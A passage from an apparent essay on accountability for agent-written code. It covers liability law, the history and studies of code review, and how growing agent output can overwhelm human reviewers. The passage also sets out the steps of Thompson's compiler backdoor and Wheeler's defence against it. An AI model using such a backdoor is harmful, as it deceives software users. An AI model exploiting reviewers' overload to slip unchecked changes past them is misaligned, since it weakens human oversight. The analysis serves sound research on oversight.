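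A company can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have warned them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. On this reasoning, a software company that releases unread code can still face a negligence claim, even if every other company does the same. The decision could also count against a company that relies on human reading alone, if an affordable tool would have caught the fault.

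In Europe, negligence rules vary by country. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to harmonise the rules on evidence and the burden of proof in such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The issue returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm from their models, as other manufacturers are for their products. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, urged the Commission to revive the directive, while Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that also covers AI development and testing. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

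The Commission has taken a similar line. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), an interview published a few days before the debate, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says the Act lets the authorities demand information from AI companies and fine them. These powers may prevent some harm, but a fine does not compensate the people harmed. Uuk also names Axel Voss, a centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law, so opinion doesn't divide entirely along party lines. Whether any new law covered ordinary code written by an AI agent would depend on its wording.

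### Software and AI in American law

US product liability law varies by state. Under the most common version, a seller is liable for physical harm from an unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller took all possible care. The American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law, the Restatements, were written with tangible products in mind. The more recent one, from 1998, can also cover intangible goods that are distributed and used in ways sufficiently similar to tangible ones.

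According to the European Law Institute, American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. It describes a case in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective or negligent design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. That case concerned harm to a social media user, which is quite different from a fault in business software. The American Law Institute has been working on principles of civil liability for AI since 2024, and two federal proposals that would affect AI liability were under discussion in mid-2026.

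For the customer in the contractor example, the type of loss is a bigger obstacle than the definition of a product. Many American courts do not let a business recover purely financial losses through product liability or negligence when it could have dealt with the risk in a contract. The customer had a contract, which capped its recovery at $30,000.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company that let an agent write and merge a change therefore can't defend itself against a claim over that change by saying the agent acted on its own.

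However, the law does not make the company automatically liable. The claimant still needs a ground for the claim, such as negligence, and the company can dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. The access company might argue that it couldn't have foreseen this particular line of code. A court could well answer that the company only needed to foresee that an agent that lacked the rule on revoked accounts might break it.

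How the law applies to coding agents is also somewhat uncertain. The function that let the former contractor in contained no AI, so the claimant would have to argue that the agent caused the harm by writing it. That seems a natural reading of the law.

### The claims over the revived account

Suppose that the access company and its customer are both in the EU, in a country that has put the directive into national law, and that the access software came onto the market after the new rules began. These are the main claims that could follow from the theft:

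| Who could sue | Whom | For which losses | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | The access company | Cost of the breach, lost business | Contract | Disclaimer and cap on damages |
| People named in the stolen records | The customer, perhaps also the access company | Harm from the loss of their personal data | Data protection law | Showing a breach of that law and resulting harm |
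| The customer | The former contractor | The whole loss | Unlawful access and theft | The contractor may be unable to pay |
| The access company | The agent vendor | Whatever it had to pay the customer | Contract | Terms that make the user responsible for the code |

None of these claims is based on the Product Liability Directive. The customer is a company, its loss is financial, and the thief copied the records without destroying them. Even deleting them would not have brought the loss under the directive, which also excludes business records. The people named in the records are natural persons, but a leak of their data does not by itself give them a claim under the directive.

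The engineer who made the request is unlikely to be sued, because employers are generally liable to outsiders for their employees' carelessness at work and the company has more money. Its managers could still discipline the engineer. The access company might also argue that the customer was partly to blame for its own loss, since the customer's manager hadn't checked the list of contractors.

The directive would apply if, for example, a landlord used the same software to control the doors of a block of flats, and the former contractor got in and injured a tenant. The tenant could sue the access company without having signed a contract with it. The product's purpose was to keep such people out, so the tenant would have a good argument that it was defective. Neither the contractor's crime nor the cap in the landlord's contract would reduce the company's liability. If the contractor had instead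 deleted a tenant's family photographs from a computer in the building, the tenant could claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed.

The company could thus owe a little or a lot for the same eight lines of code, depending on who was harmed and how. Whether anyone had read the code would matter little to the injured tenant's claim, but it could matter a great deal to a negligence claim or to a customer's attempt to get past the liability cap by showing gross negligence.

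The company may have to explain the fault to the authorities well before any of these cases reaches a court. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. If the Act covers the access software, the company would have three days to work out how a function that nobody there had read gave a dismissed contractor access again.

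## Code reading as a ground for accountability

To meet the three-day deadline, somebody at the access company will have to open the file and read the function. For most of the history of commercial software, a company in that position could expect that a programmer had read the code before its release and could say what it did. Few people spelled out why this made anyone accountable, but the reasoning seems to run as follows:

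1. To answer for a piece of software, a person must be able to explain what it does.
2. The source code says completely what the software does.
3. A competent programmer can learn what the code says by reading it.
4. Reviewers are competent programmers, and they read the changes they approve.
5. A person who can explain a change and chooses to approve it takes on a duty to answer for it.
6. Therefore, when a reviewer approves a change, someone is answerable for it.

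The argument depends on the duty in premise 5, which usually goes unstated. A security researcher who analyzes the function after the theft may explain it better than anyone at the company, yet owes the customer no explanation. The reviewer does owe one, because the reviewer could have stopped the change but let it through.

Premise 1 holds only if it is read loosely. Managers answer for plenty of work they have never read, generally by asking someone who has. A customer or court needs the company to produce someone who understands the code, and whether that same person faces the consequences matters less.

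### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Early programmers often treated their programs as private work. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg urged them to read each other's code, arguing that people who see a program as an extension of themselves are bad at noticing its faults. He called programming without this attachment "egoless programming".

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM turned reading into a formal procedure, the code inspection. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) lists its stages: planning, an overview, preparation, a meeting with the author and reviewers in one room, rework and a follow-up. At the meeting, one participant paraphrased the work aloud, piece by piece, while the others looked for errors, and this also exposed any passage that nobody there could explain.

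Inspections were good at finding defects, but they were slow. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites a finding that scheduling alone wasted 20 per cent of the time a traditional inspection took. Open-source projects needed a different method because their contributors were scattered around the world, and until the late 2000s most of the large ones reviewed changes by email. A contributor sent a proposed change to a mailing list, other members criticised it, and a core developer added it to the code base once it seemed good enough. Some projects let trusted developers add their changes first and reviewed them afterwards, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI now does.

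Specialised review tools then brought some order to all this email. Google, Microsoft and Facebook built their own, and GitHub's pull requests offered everyone else a similar procedure. Not all of these tools required approval; Microsoft's CodeFlow let authors submit changes without it. In 2013, Peter Rigby and Christian Bird found that very different projects had converged on quick, informal reviews of small changes, typically by two people, and that the aim had shifted from finding defects to solving problems as a group.

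Review thus became routine at many companies, but the amount of reading behind each approval probably shrank. A Fagan inspection required several people who had prepared for it, whereas a reviewer can approve a pull request with one click and decides how much of the code to read first.

### What the standards ask for

Some industries have written code review into their rules, though less firmly than one might expect. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release. If they do this by hand, the reviewer must know about secure coding and review techniques and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the result. But the current version of the standard also accepts automated review, and the conditions on the reviewer apply only to manual review.

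The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Secure Software Development Framework distinguishes code review, in which a person looks at the code, from code analysis, in which tools search it for problems. Each organisation decides whether to use one or both.

DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, is stricter. It grades software by how serious the consequences of a failure would be. Except in the lowest grades, the developer must verify that the source code matches its detailed requirements, and in the two most critical grades someone other than the code's author must do this. The developer must also be able to trace code back to requirements, so an assessor can ask why a given piece of code exists. Even under this standard, a tool can replace the second person, although the developer may then have to produce evidence that the tool is reliable enough.

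All three standards assume that people can read the code. But a company could satisfy the first two, at least on paper, without anyone reading it, because both treat reading as one way of finding faults rather than as the basis for holding someone accountable.

### What source code leaves out

In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a program can do something that appears nowhere in its source code. The attack works through the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the machine:

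1. The attacker alters the compiler so that whenever it translates Unix's login program, it adds a back door that accepts a secret password. The login program's source looks perfectly innocent, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see the trick.
2. The attacker adds a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translates the source of a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the result.
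3. The attacker translates this version once, installs it, and puts the compiler's original source back. From then on, anyone who uses the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets a compiler with both alterations.

A reviewer could now read every line of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, and still be mistaken about who can log in.

In the 2000s David A. Wheeler worked out a defence against Thompson's attack, a test that uses a second, independent compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, compiles the same source again with the result, and compares the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler. Under the right conditions, a difference exposes the tampering, unless the second compiler carries the same back door. Reading source code is therefore still useful, but a reader can treat it as a complete description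 of the program only with reason to trust the tools that translate it.

A more ordinary limit is that reviewers don't read a whole code base before approving an eight-line change. The source code describes the program completely only when taken as a whole. In the contractor example, anyone who reads the function can see that it sets an account to "active", but whether an active account still accepts its old password depends on the login code, which is in another file.

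The code also doesn't show what the program is for. A senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of a review is "understanding the reason of the change", and others agreed. Written descriptions often didn't help enough, so reviewers ran the code, sent emails and, 20 to 40 per cent of the time, went to talk to the author in person. Earlier research at Microsoft had found that review discussions consisted mainly of explaining the reasons for a design. Reviewers therefore got much of what they needed to justify a change from conversation with an author who had reasons for it and could explain them.

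### How well people read

The best-known experiment on reading as a way to find faults is by Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, which a journal published in 1987. They compared three techniques:

- In code reading, participants worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification.
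- In functional testing, they chose test cases from the specification without looking at the code, ran the program, and compared its behaviour with what the specification described.
- In structural testing, they looked at the code and wrote enough test cases to run every statement at least once.

The participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals, with an average of ten years of experience, from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. Each participant worked on three of four small programs, which were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-processing functions and a database of references. The programs contained 34 faults, some made by the original programmers and others planted by the researchers. None of the code had comments, which put the readers at a disadvantage.

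Among the professionals, code reading found more faults than either kind of testing, and found them faster. Most of them had relied on functional testing before, so habit doesn't explain the result. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a NASA report on what appears to be the same trial, adds that reading also cost the least. In one group of students, reading tied with functional testing and both beat structural testing, while in the other group the three techniques did equally well. Reading may be more effective for people with experience.

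The techniques also caught different faults. Code reading was best at finding errors in how parts of a program connect, and functional testing was best at finding errors in control, meaning which steps run and when. A team that drops either technique should expect to miss some of these faults.

When participants estimated what share of the faults they had found, code readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least accurate. This minor result may be the most interesting one for accountability. Someone who has to answer for a program needs a realistic idea of what they might have missed, and reading the code seems to provide a better one than watching the program pass tests.

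The experiment supports premise 3, within limits. The participants read small, complete programs by a demanding method and had a specification to compare them with. All the faults were in the code, so the experiment can't show whether readers would notice that a rule is missing from the specification, as in the contractor example.

A reviewer's competence also depends on knowing the particular code. In a survey by Bacchelli and Bird, 91 per cent of 873 Microsoft programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 per cent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that programmers at Microsoft judged only 33 per cent of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code base before. By the reviewer's third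 review of the same part, the figure was about 67 per cent, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. A skilled programmer who is new to the code is thus a fairly weak reviewer at first, but learns quickly.

Reviewers get to know authors as well as files, including which colleague forgets edge cases and which one is careless about security. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that reviewers lose this advantage when a language model wrote the change.

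### What reviewers did in practice

Reading leaves few traces, so it is harder to establish whether reviewers read the code they approve. Researchers have mostly studied the comments that reviewers write.

Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 people at Microsoft review code and interviewed them, surveyed managers and programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most popular reason for doing reviews, and 44 per cent of both managers and programmers ranked it first. Yet only 14 per cent of the comments were about defects. The largest group, 29 per cent, suggested improvements such as clearer or tidier code, and the second-largest consisted of questions and answers about what the change was for.

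Most of the defects that those comments pointed out were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Only five of the 570 comments dealt with security. One developer with more than nine years at the company had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same change. Reviewers who don't understand a change can still comment on its layout, and Bacchelli and Bird think this explains much of the gap between what people hope to get from reviews and what they actually get.

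Czerwonka and colleagues found nearly the same proportions: about 15 per cent of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Their title claims more than this evidence supports. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of comments about defects does not show what share of defects reviewers find. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments on a batch of changes, and 15 of them each identify a different defect. If the batch contained 16 defects, the reviewers caught all but one, but if it contained 150, they caught only a tenth. Neither Microsoft study counted the defects that reviewers missed.

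At Google, Sadowski and colleagues analysed the records of about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016. Every change to the main code base had to be reviewed, but the process was light. The median change altered 24 lines, and over three-quarters of changes had a single reviewer. Most changes received no comments apart from the approval. In a small survey about specific recent changes, only two of 44 engineers said the comments had found a bug, though all 44 considered code review valuable.

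Time records suggest that many Google reviewers who approved a change without comment had read its couple of dozen lines with some care and had nothing to add. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, and the median number of changes reviewed was four a week, which works out to about 40 minutes per change. This estimate is crude, because the two figures come from different periods and the clock kept running during pauses of up to ten minutes.

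The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that it was mainly meant to force developers to write code that others could understand, rather than to catch bugs. Review also meant that more than one person would know each piece of code, so the knowledge was more likely to stay in the company when somebody left. On this account, review at Google was partly a way to keep premise 3 true, because code stays readable if its author has to get it past a reviewer.

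*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) links careless review to more defects in open-source software. The study examined four releases of three large projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, the researchers measured the share of changes that were reviewed and how much reviewers took part, and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They used a regression model to separate the effect of review from other predictors of defects, such as a component's size, complexity and previous faults.

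Components with little review participation had up to five more defects than the model would otherwise predict. Low review coverage was associated with up to two more, and the association was significant in only two of the four releases. This fits the view that reviewers' engagement matters more than whether a review took place. A longer version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), found that reviewers' expertise in the code was also associated with fewer defects.

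These results are correlations, and they might arise because rushed teams both review carelessly and write bad code. Participation is also an imperfect measure of reading, since a careful reviewer who has no objections looks disengaged. Even so, the results make it hard to treat all approvals as equal.

Premise 4 is therefore half true. Many reviewers read carefully, particularly when the change was small and they knew the files. Others skimmed, but their approvals were recorded in the same way.

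### What an approval commits the reviewer to

Farrag and Saber (2026) argue in *Where Accountability Lives* that an approval on any pull request shows that someone with the authority to approve it did so, but not what that person understood. They stress that this gap is older than coding agents, and cite the Microsoft and Google studies as evidence.

Reviewers are still accountable despite the gap, because their duty to answer comes from approving the change, whatever they understood of it. A manager can fairly ask why a reviewer approved a change without reading it, and "I was busy" is an answer, though a poor one. Reviewers need to read the code to say anything useful about it. If an organisation collects approvals without making time for reading, its reviewers will owe explanations they can't give.

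In *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering*, Alami and Ernst (2024) interviewed 12 engineers and found that code review strengthened two kinds of pressure on them to be accountable. Employers apply one through bonuses, performance reviews and refused promotions. The other, which Alami and Ernst call grassroots accountability, comes from colleagues' expectations and the engineers' own standards.

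Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, added four interviews to those 12 and found four motives behind engineers' sense of accountability for their code: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the work and reputation. One engineer worried about being in the bottom fifth of the team if layoffs came. Another took care because later developers would have to work with the code, even though "no one will ask me if the code is not clean". By Bovens's definition, that engineer was not accountable for clean code, because nobody was going to ask about it. The studies measure a feeling of accountability, which can exist without a forum and can be absent in someone whom a forum holds to account.

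The researchers then ran four focus groups with 23 developers. In the first hour of each session, participants reviewed prepared code in assigned roles, for example as juniors reviewing a senior colleague's work. Pride became less prominent as they took in each other's criticism, and they began to describe the code's quality as a shared responsibility. One participant expressed premise 5 when talking about approving a colleague's change: "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author."

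In the second hour, the participants discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code they had written for their jobs or for open-source projects. The sense of shared responsibility broke down. One developer took the comments less seriously than a colleague's because "you cannot hold the model accountable". Another said that if a model did the reviewing, the author would be the only person responsible. The code in these sessions still had a human author to take that responsibility, but when an agent writes the code as well, nobody in the exchange feels accountable.

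Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, had 20 engineers receive reviews of their own code from two or three people and then one from ChatGPT. Criticism from colleagues provoked stronger emotions, which engineers managed by reframing the comment, talking it through, avoiding it or getting defensive. ChatGPT was consistently polite, so they had much less emotion to manage and instead put their effort into understanding its long and sometimes off-target comments. If engineers are careful partly because they don't want to look bad in front of a colleague, they may write less careful code for a reviewer that can't think less of them. The study didn't measure the code, so this is a guess.

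These studies are suggestive at best. They share authors and some interviewees, and the focus groups were paid freelancers acting out a review for an hour. The focus groups used a model from early 2024, and participants might well trust today's models more. But more capable models would not obviously resolve the complaint that nobody can hold a model to account, because that complaint does not depend on the quality of the model's comments.

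Alami and colleagues draw on psychological research showing that people who learn only afterwards that they must account for a decision tend to defend what they have already done. But an author who knows that a colleague will read the code can still improve it. One manager at Microsoft valued review as a "discipline of explaining your code to your peers" and thought the process was perhaps more important than its result.

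### What code reading did

In a good review, one act of reading served several purposes at once. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, warns that companies will automate the search for defects and lose the rest without noticing. There were five things that reading did:

1. **It found defects.** Experienced readers in Basili and Selby's experiment did better than testers. Everyday reviewers mostly caught small slips, and they missed more when they didn't know the code.
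2. **It gave someone enough understanding to explain the change.** After a careful review, at least one person besides the author could say what the code did and, if they had asked, why the team wanted it. This lasted only as long as that person remembered the change and stayed with the company.
3. **It left a sign that someone had looked.** The approval carried a name and a date, so a manager or an investigator knew whom to ask. It was weak evidence that the person had read the code.
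4. **It spread knowledge through the team.** Developers at Google had seen far more files than they had edited, because they had reviewed the others. Comments on their own changes also became less frequent with experience, which Sadowski and colleagues take as a sign that the teaching worked.
5. **It made authors careful.** They wrote for a colleague who would read the code and might think less of them. The support for this comes mainly from what engineers and managers say about themselves, so it is the least certain of the five.

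## Whether people can read and understand what agents write

Code reading can serve these purposes only when someone reads and understands the change. Coding agents produce more code than people have time to read, and faults can be hard to spot in code that looks finished. Agents also take over much of the work that taught programmers to read code. Hiring more reviewers won't help much if they can't recognise faults.

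### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that beyond a certain volume of changes, nobody can be responsible for individual ones, even when everyone follows the rules. They define authority over a decision as having the formal right to trigger it and being recognised by the organisation as the decision-maker, whether or not the person or system understands the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it might fail, well enough to warrant responsibility. It depends on time, attention and access to the code, so even an expert can lack it on a busy day.

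A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision D has taken effect and no entity E has both authority and capacity:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Suppose a reviewer has 60 long changes to approve before the end of the day. Only she has the authority to approve them, but she has time to study only a few. Nobody has both the authority and the capacity to judge the rest, even though she has broken no rule.

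Suppose decisions that need approval arrive at rate G, and a reviewer can meaningfully verify them at rate H. While G ≤ H, she can study every change. As G rises above H, she has less time for each change, and once G > τH, she no longer has the minimum time needed to understand one. The threshold τ varies with her expertise, her tools and the difficulty of the changes. Romanchuk and Bondar call this shift a phase transition, after which review stops filtering changes and becomes "ritual review". The reviewer still approves or rejects changes, but her choice no longer depends on what she understands, and the records don't show that this has changed.

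They derive this from five conditions:

1. Agents can generate decisions faster than any fixed H.
2. Approval takes a formal human act.
3. Nobody owns changes in batches.
4. The organisation favours output over careful checking.
5. The organisation assigns authority one decision at a time.

The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, among which they count merging and deploying.

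Companies often respond to a bad release by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes the vacuum worse. A reviewer can see in a second that every check has passed, while studying the diff might take half an hour, so when she is short of time she looks at the checks. Adding more checks makes a pass more reassuring but doesn't give her any more time. Eventually reviewers stop routinely opening the code, and H itself falls.

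They see three ways to address this, each with a drawback. A company can limit what its agents produce, make someone answerable for a whole batch or system, or let the system deploy on its own authority and accept liability for the results.

The paper contains no data, and its examples are schematic. Romanchuk and Bondar maintain that they don't need to measure τ because the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

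### How long a week's code takes to read

Other sources allow a rough estimate of G and H. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites one participant who had gone from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000.

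Formal code inspections show how fast people read code when they read it carefully. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which borrows its methods from software, puts the usual rate at 100 to 200 lines an hour. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports a higher rate of about 630 lines an hour, though that count includes blank lines and comments.

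| Lines read per hour | Hours to read 10,000 lines | Hours to read 20,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 630 | 16 | 32 |

Reviewing one developer's weekly output at the careful pace would take a colleague more than a full working week, and possibly five weeks. At the fastest pace, a colleague could finish in two to four days but would miss more errors. The spreadsheet guide cites measurements from 1991 in which inspectors found errors in 3.7 per cent of lines when working at 150 lines an hour, 1.5 per cent at 450 and 0.8 per cent at 750.

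Few developers can spend their whole week reading. The median developer in the Google study spent 2.6 hours a week on review, enough to read 520 lines at 200 lines an hour. If everyone on a team committed 10,000 to 20,000 lines a week and a colleague had to read every line, G would be 19 to 38 times H. A reviewer would have to read one to two lines a second to finish in 2.6 hours.

This is probably an overestimate for most teams, because it relies on the account of one person, who builds coding agents for a living. Some of those lines were presumably tests and documentation, which a reviewer can skim. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding that only 44 per cent of the code agents produce ends up in commits, but that doesn't lower the estimate, because the 10,000 to 20,000 lines had already been committed. The inspection rates also overstate what a lone reviewer can do, because they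 assume a team. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) estimates that an inspector working alone would catch only 20 to 40 per cent of errors. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, G would still be two to four times H.

### Testing the assumptions

So G can easily exceed H, but that doesn't mean responsibility disappears. Romanchuk and Bondar define capacity as enough understanding to warrant responsibility, which builds part of their conclusion into the definition. The reviewer who approves 60 changes is still accountable for all of them, even those she can't explain. The revived account would not count as a vacuum, because the engineer had the capacity to check eight lines and didn't check them.

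The 1991 inspection figures also cast doubt on the phase transition. Fault detection fell by more than half as inspection speed rose from 150 to 450 lines an hour, and again by nearly half from 450 to 750, which looks more like a steady decline than a sudden collapse. This doesn't refute the claim, because finding faults differs somewhat from understanding a change. But if the decline is gradual, overloaded reviewers still do some good, and a company that halves their load benefits even if G stays above H.

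Many companies require approval for each change. In one survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 57 per cent of organisations required manual human review of all AI-generated code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI doesn't require approval for each change, and its agents can merge their own work. Dropping the requirement gets rid of reviews that are only a formality, but changes that nobody understands still go out. It does make it clearer whom to ask about them, because somebody chose to run the team that way and can be made to defend the choice.

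The size of G is also a choice. Some of the developers in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommend small changes, and one never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. That keeps G below H but gives up much of the speed that agents offer. A company with an output target is unlikely to adopt such a rule.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business software firm that had such a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before.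 Automated review covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Ritual review would produce that pattern in the records, yet the rates of reverts and of fixes after merging stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have made up for the reduced human review, or people may never have caught many faults. The faults may also not have surfaced yet, or many of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, as seems to have happened at Google. In contrast, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that projects that merged agents' code without review had the largest maintenance burden from it. But badly run projects may both skip review and need more repairs, so neither study settles how much harm came from people reading less of the code.

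The claim about automated checks is the least certain part of the argument. Checks also save time, since nobody has to confirm that the code compiles, and reviewers could spend that time reading the diff. Whether they do probably depends on how much a passing check convinces them that the code is right.

### Faults that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice faults in an agent's code when nothing draws attention to them. They had 36 people who knew at least basic Python use a coding agent to write six short functions each. In two tasks, the agent's first version was correct. In two, it failed the automated checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one written requirement but passed every check. Participants could read, edit and run the code and question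 the agent about it. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One of these functions was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Anyone who tested it with a charge and an equal refund would have seen the fault, because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 tasks this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

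Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Their success rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw their results for the first three tasks, but their confidence became no more accurate.

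An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a reliable agent is hard to supervise because reviewers see few visible failures to remind them to look closely.

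The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Participants caught one fault 75 per cent of the time and another only 8 per cent. The tasks were short and nothing was at stake, so professionals reviewing their own company's product might take more care. No group looked for the same faults in human-written code, so the experiment can't show that agents' faults are harder to find than people's.

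Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a reviewer who thinks differently from the programmer will often notice a human mistake, such as one caused by a slip, a false assumption or an overloaded memory. He says a language model's mistakes are harder to notice because it produces likely text, so even its faulty code resembles correct code. Reviewers also tend to trust automated systems too much, and so check less.

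Mistakes in agents' code are plausibly harder to spot than mistakes in people's, but this is unproven, because human programmers also submit code that looks right to them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 51 per cent of developers found it difficult to spot problems in an agent's plausible-looking code, but this figure doesn't show whether they find a colleague's code easier. Agents also make at least one kind of mistake less often than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found signs of passwords or keys written directly into the code in 0.9 per cent of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2 per cent of people's.

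Spinellis's better argument is that agents remove a safeguard. Programmers who didn't understand a code base used to have trouble getting any change to work, so a working change was some evidence that its author understood the system. An agent can produce a working change for someone who only believes they understand the system. People are bad at noticing when they don't understand something. In psychological research that Spinellis cites, they greatly overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers.

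Some faults don't show in the diff. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that speeds up a product catalogue by querying the database directly, although the design requires every query to go through a separate layer. The code passes its tests, the catalogue loads faster and the new lines look harmless, so a reviewer has to know the rule to spot the fault. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, only 18 per cent of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

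### Understanding code without writing it

The person who wrote a code change used to be the one who knew it best. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent writes for them. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

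All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from snippets in some of the questions. After that they had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot to help. Nobody had told them that these tests were coming.

The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but scored much lower on the questions. The gap between the group averages was more than 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's d, p < 0.002), which researchers conventionally call large. The students with the agent did slightly better at adding features because they started from better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the students who had written their own code did better.

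Students who reviewed the agent's edits still scored lower on average than students who had used the chatbot. The seven reviewers, who accepted changes file by file, averaged 78 per cent on the questions, while six students who let changes through by typing the next request averaged 62 per cent. The reviewers also tended to know more to begin with, so reviewing the edits may not explain their higher scores.

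Someone accountable for software can look at the code, so a test of memory may exaggerate the problem. Half the questions were about what the code contained. The others were about what a piece of code was for, or how the site would behave if that code changed. The students with the agent did worse on every type except the last, which is arguably the closest to what a customer or a court would want to know. They had clearly learned less about their code, but the evidence that they couldn't reason about its behaviour is weaker. The study also used a small project and GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026 standards.

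### Losing the skill to read

Reviewers can understand a change they didn't write if they are good at reading code, a skill people develop by working with code. In January 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises with a Python library that was new to them. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), those with AI assistance finished about two minutes sooner, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz immediately afterwards. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the effect size for the quiz as d = 0.738 (p = 0.010). Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

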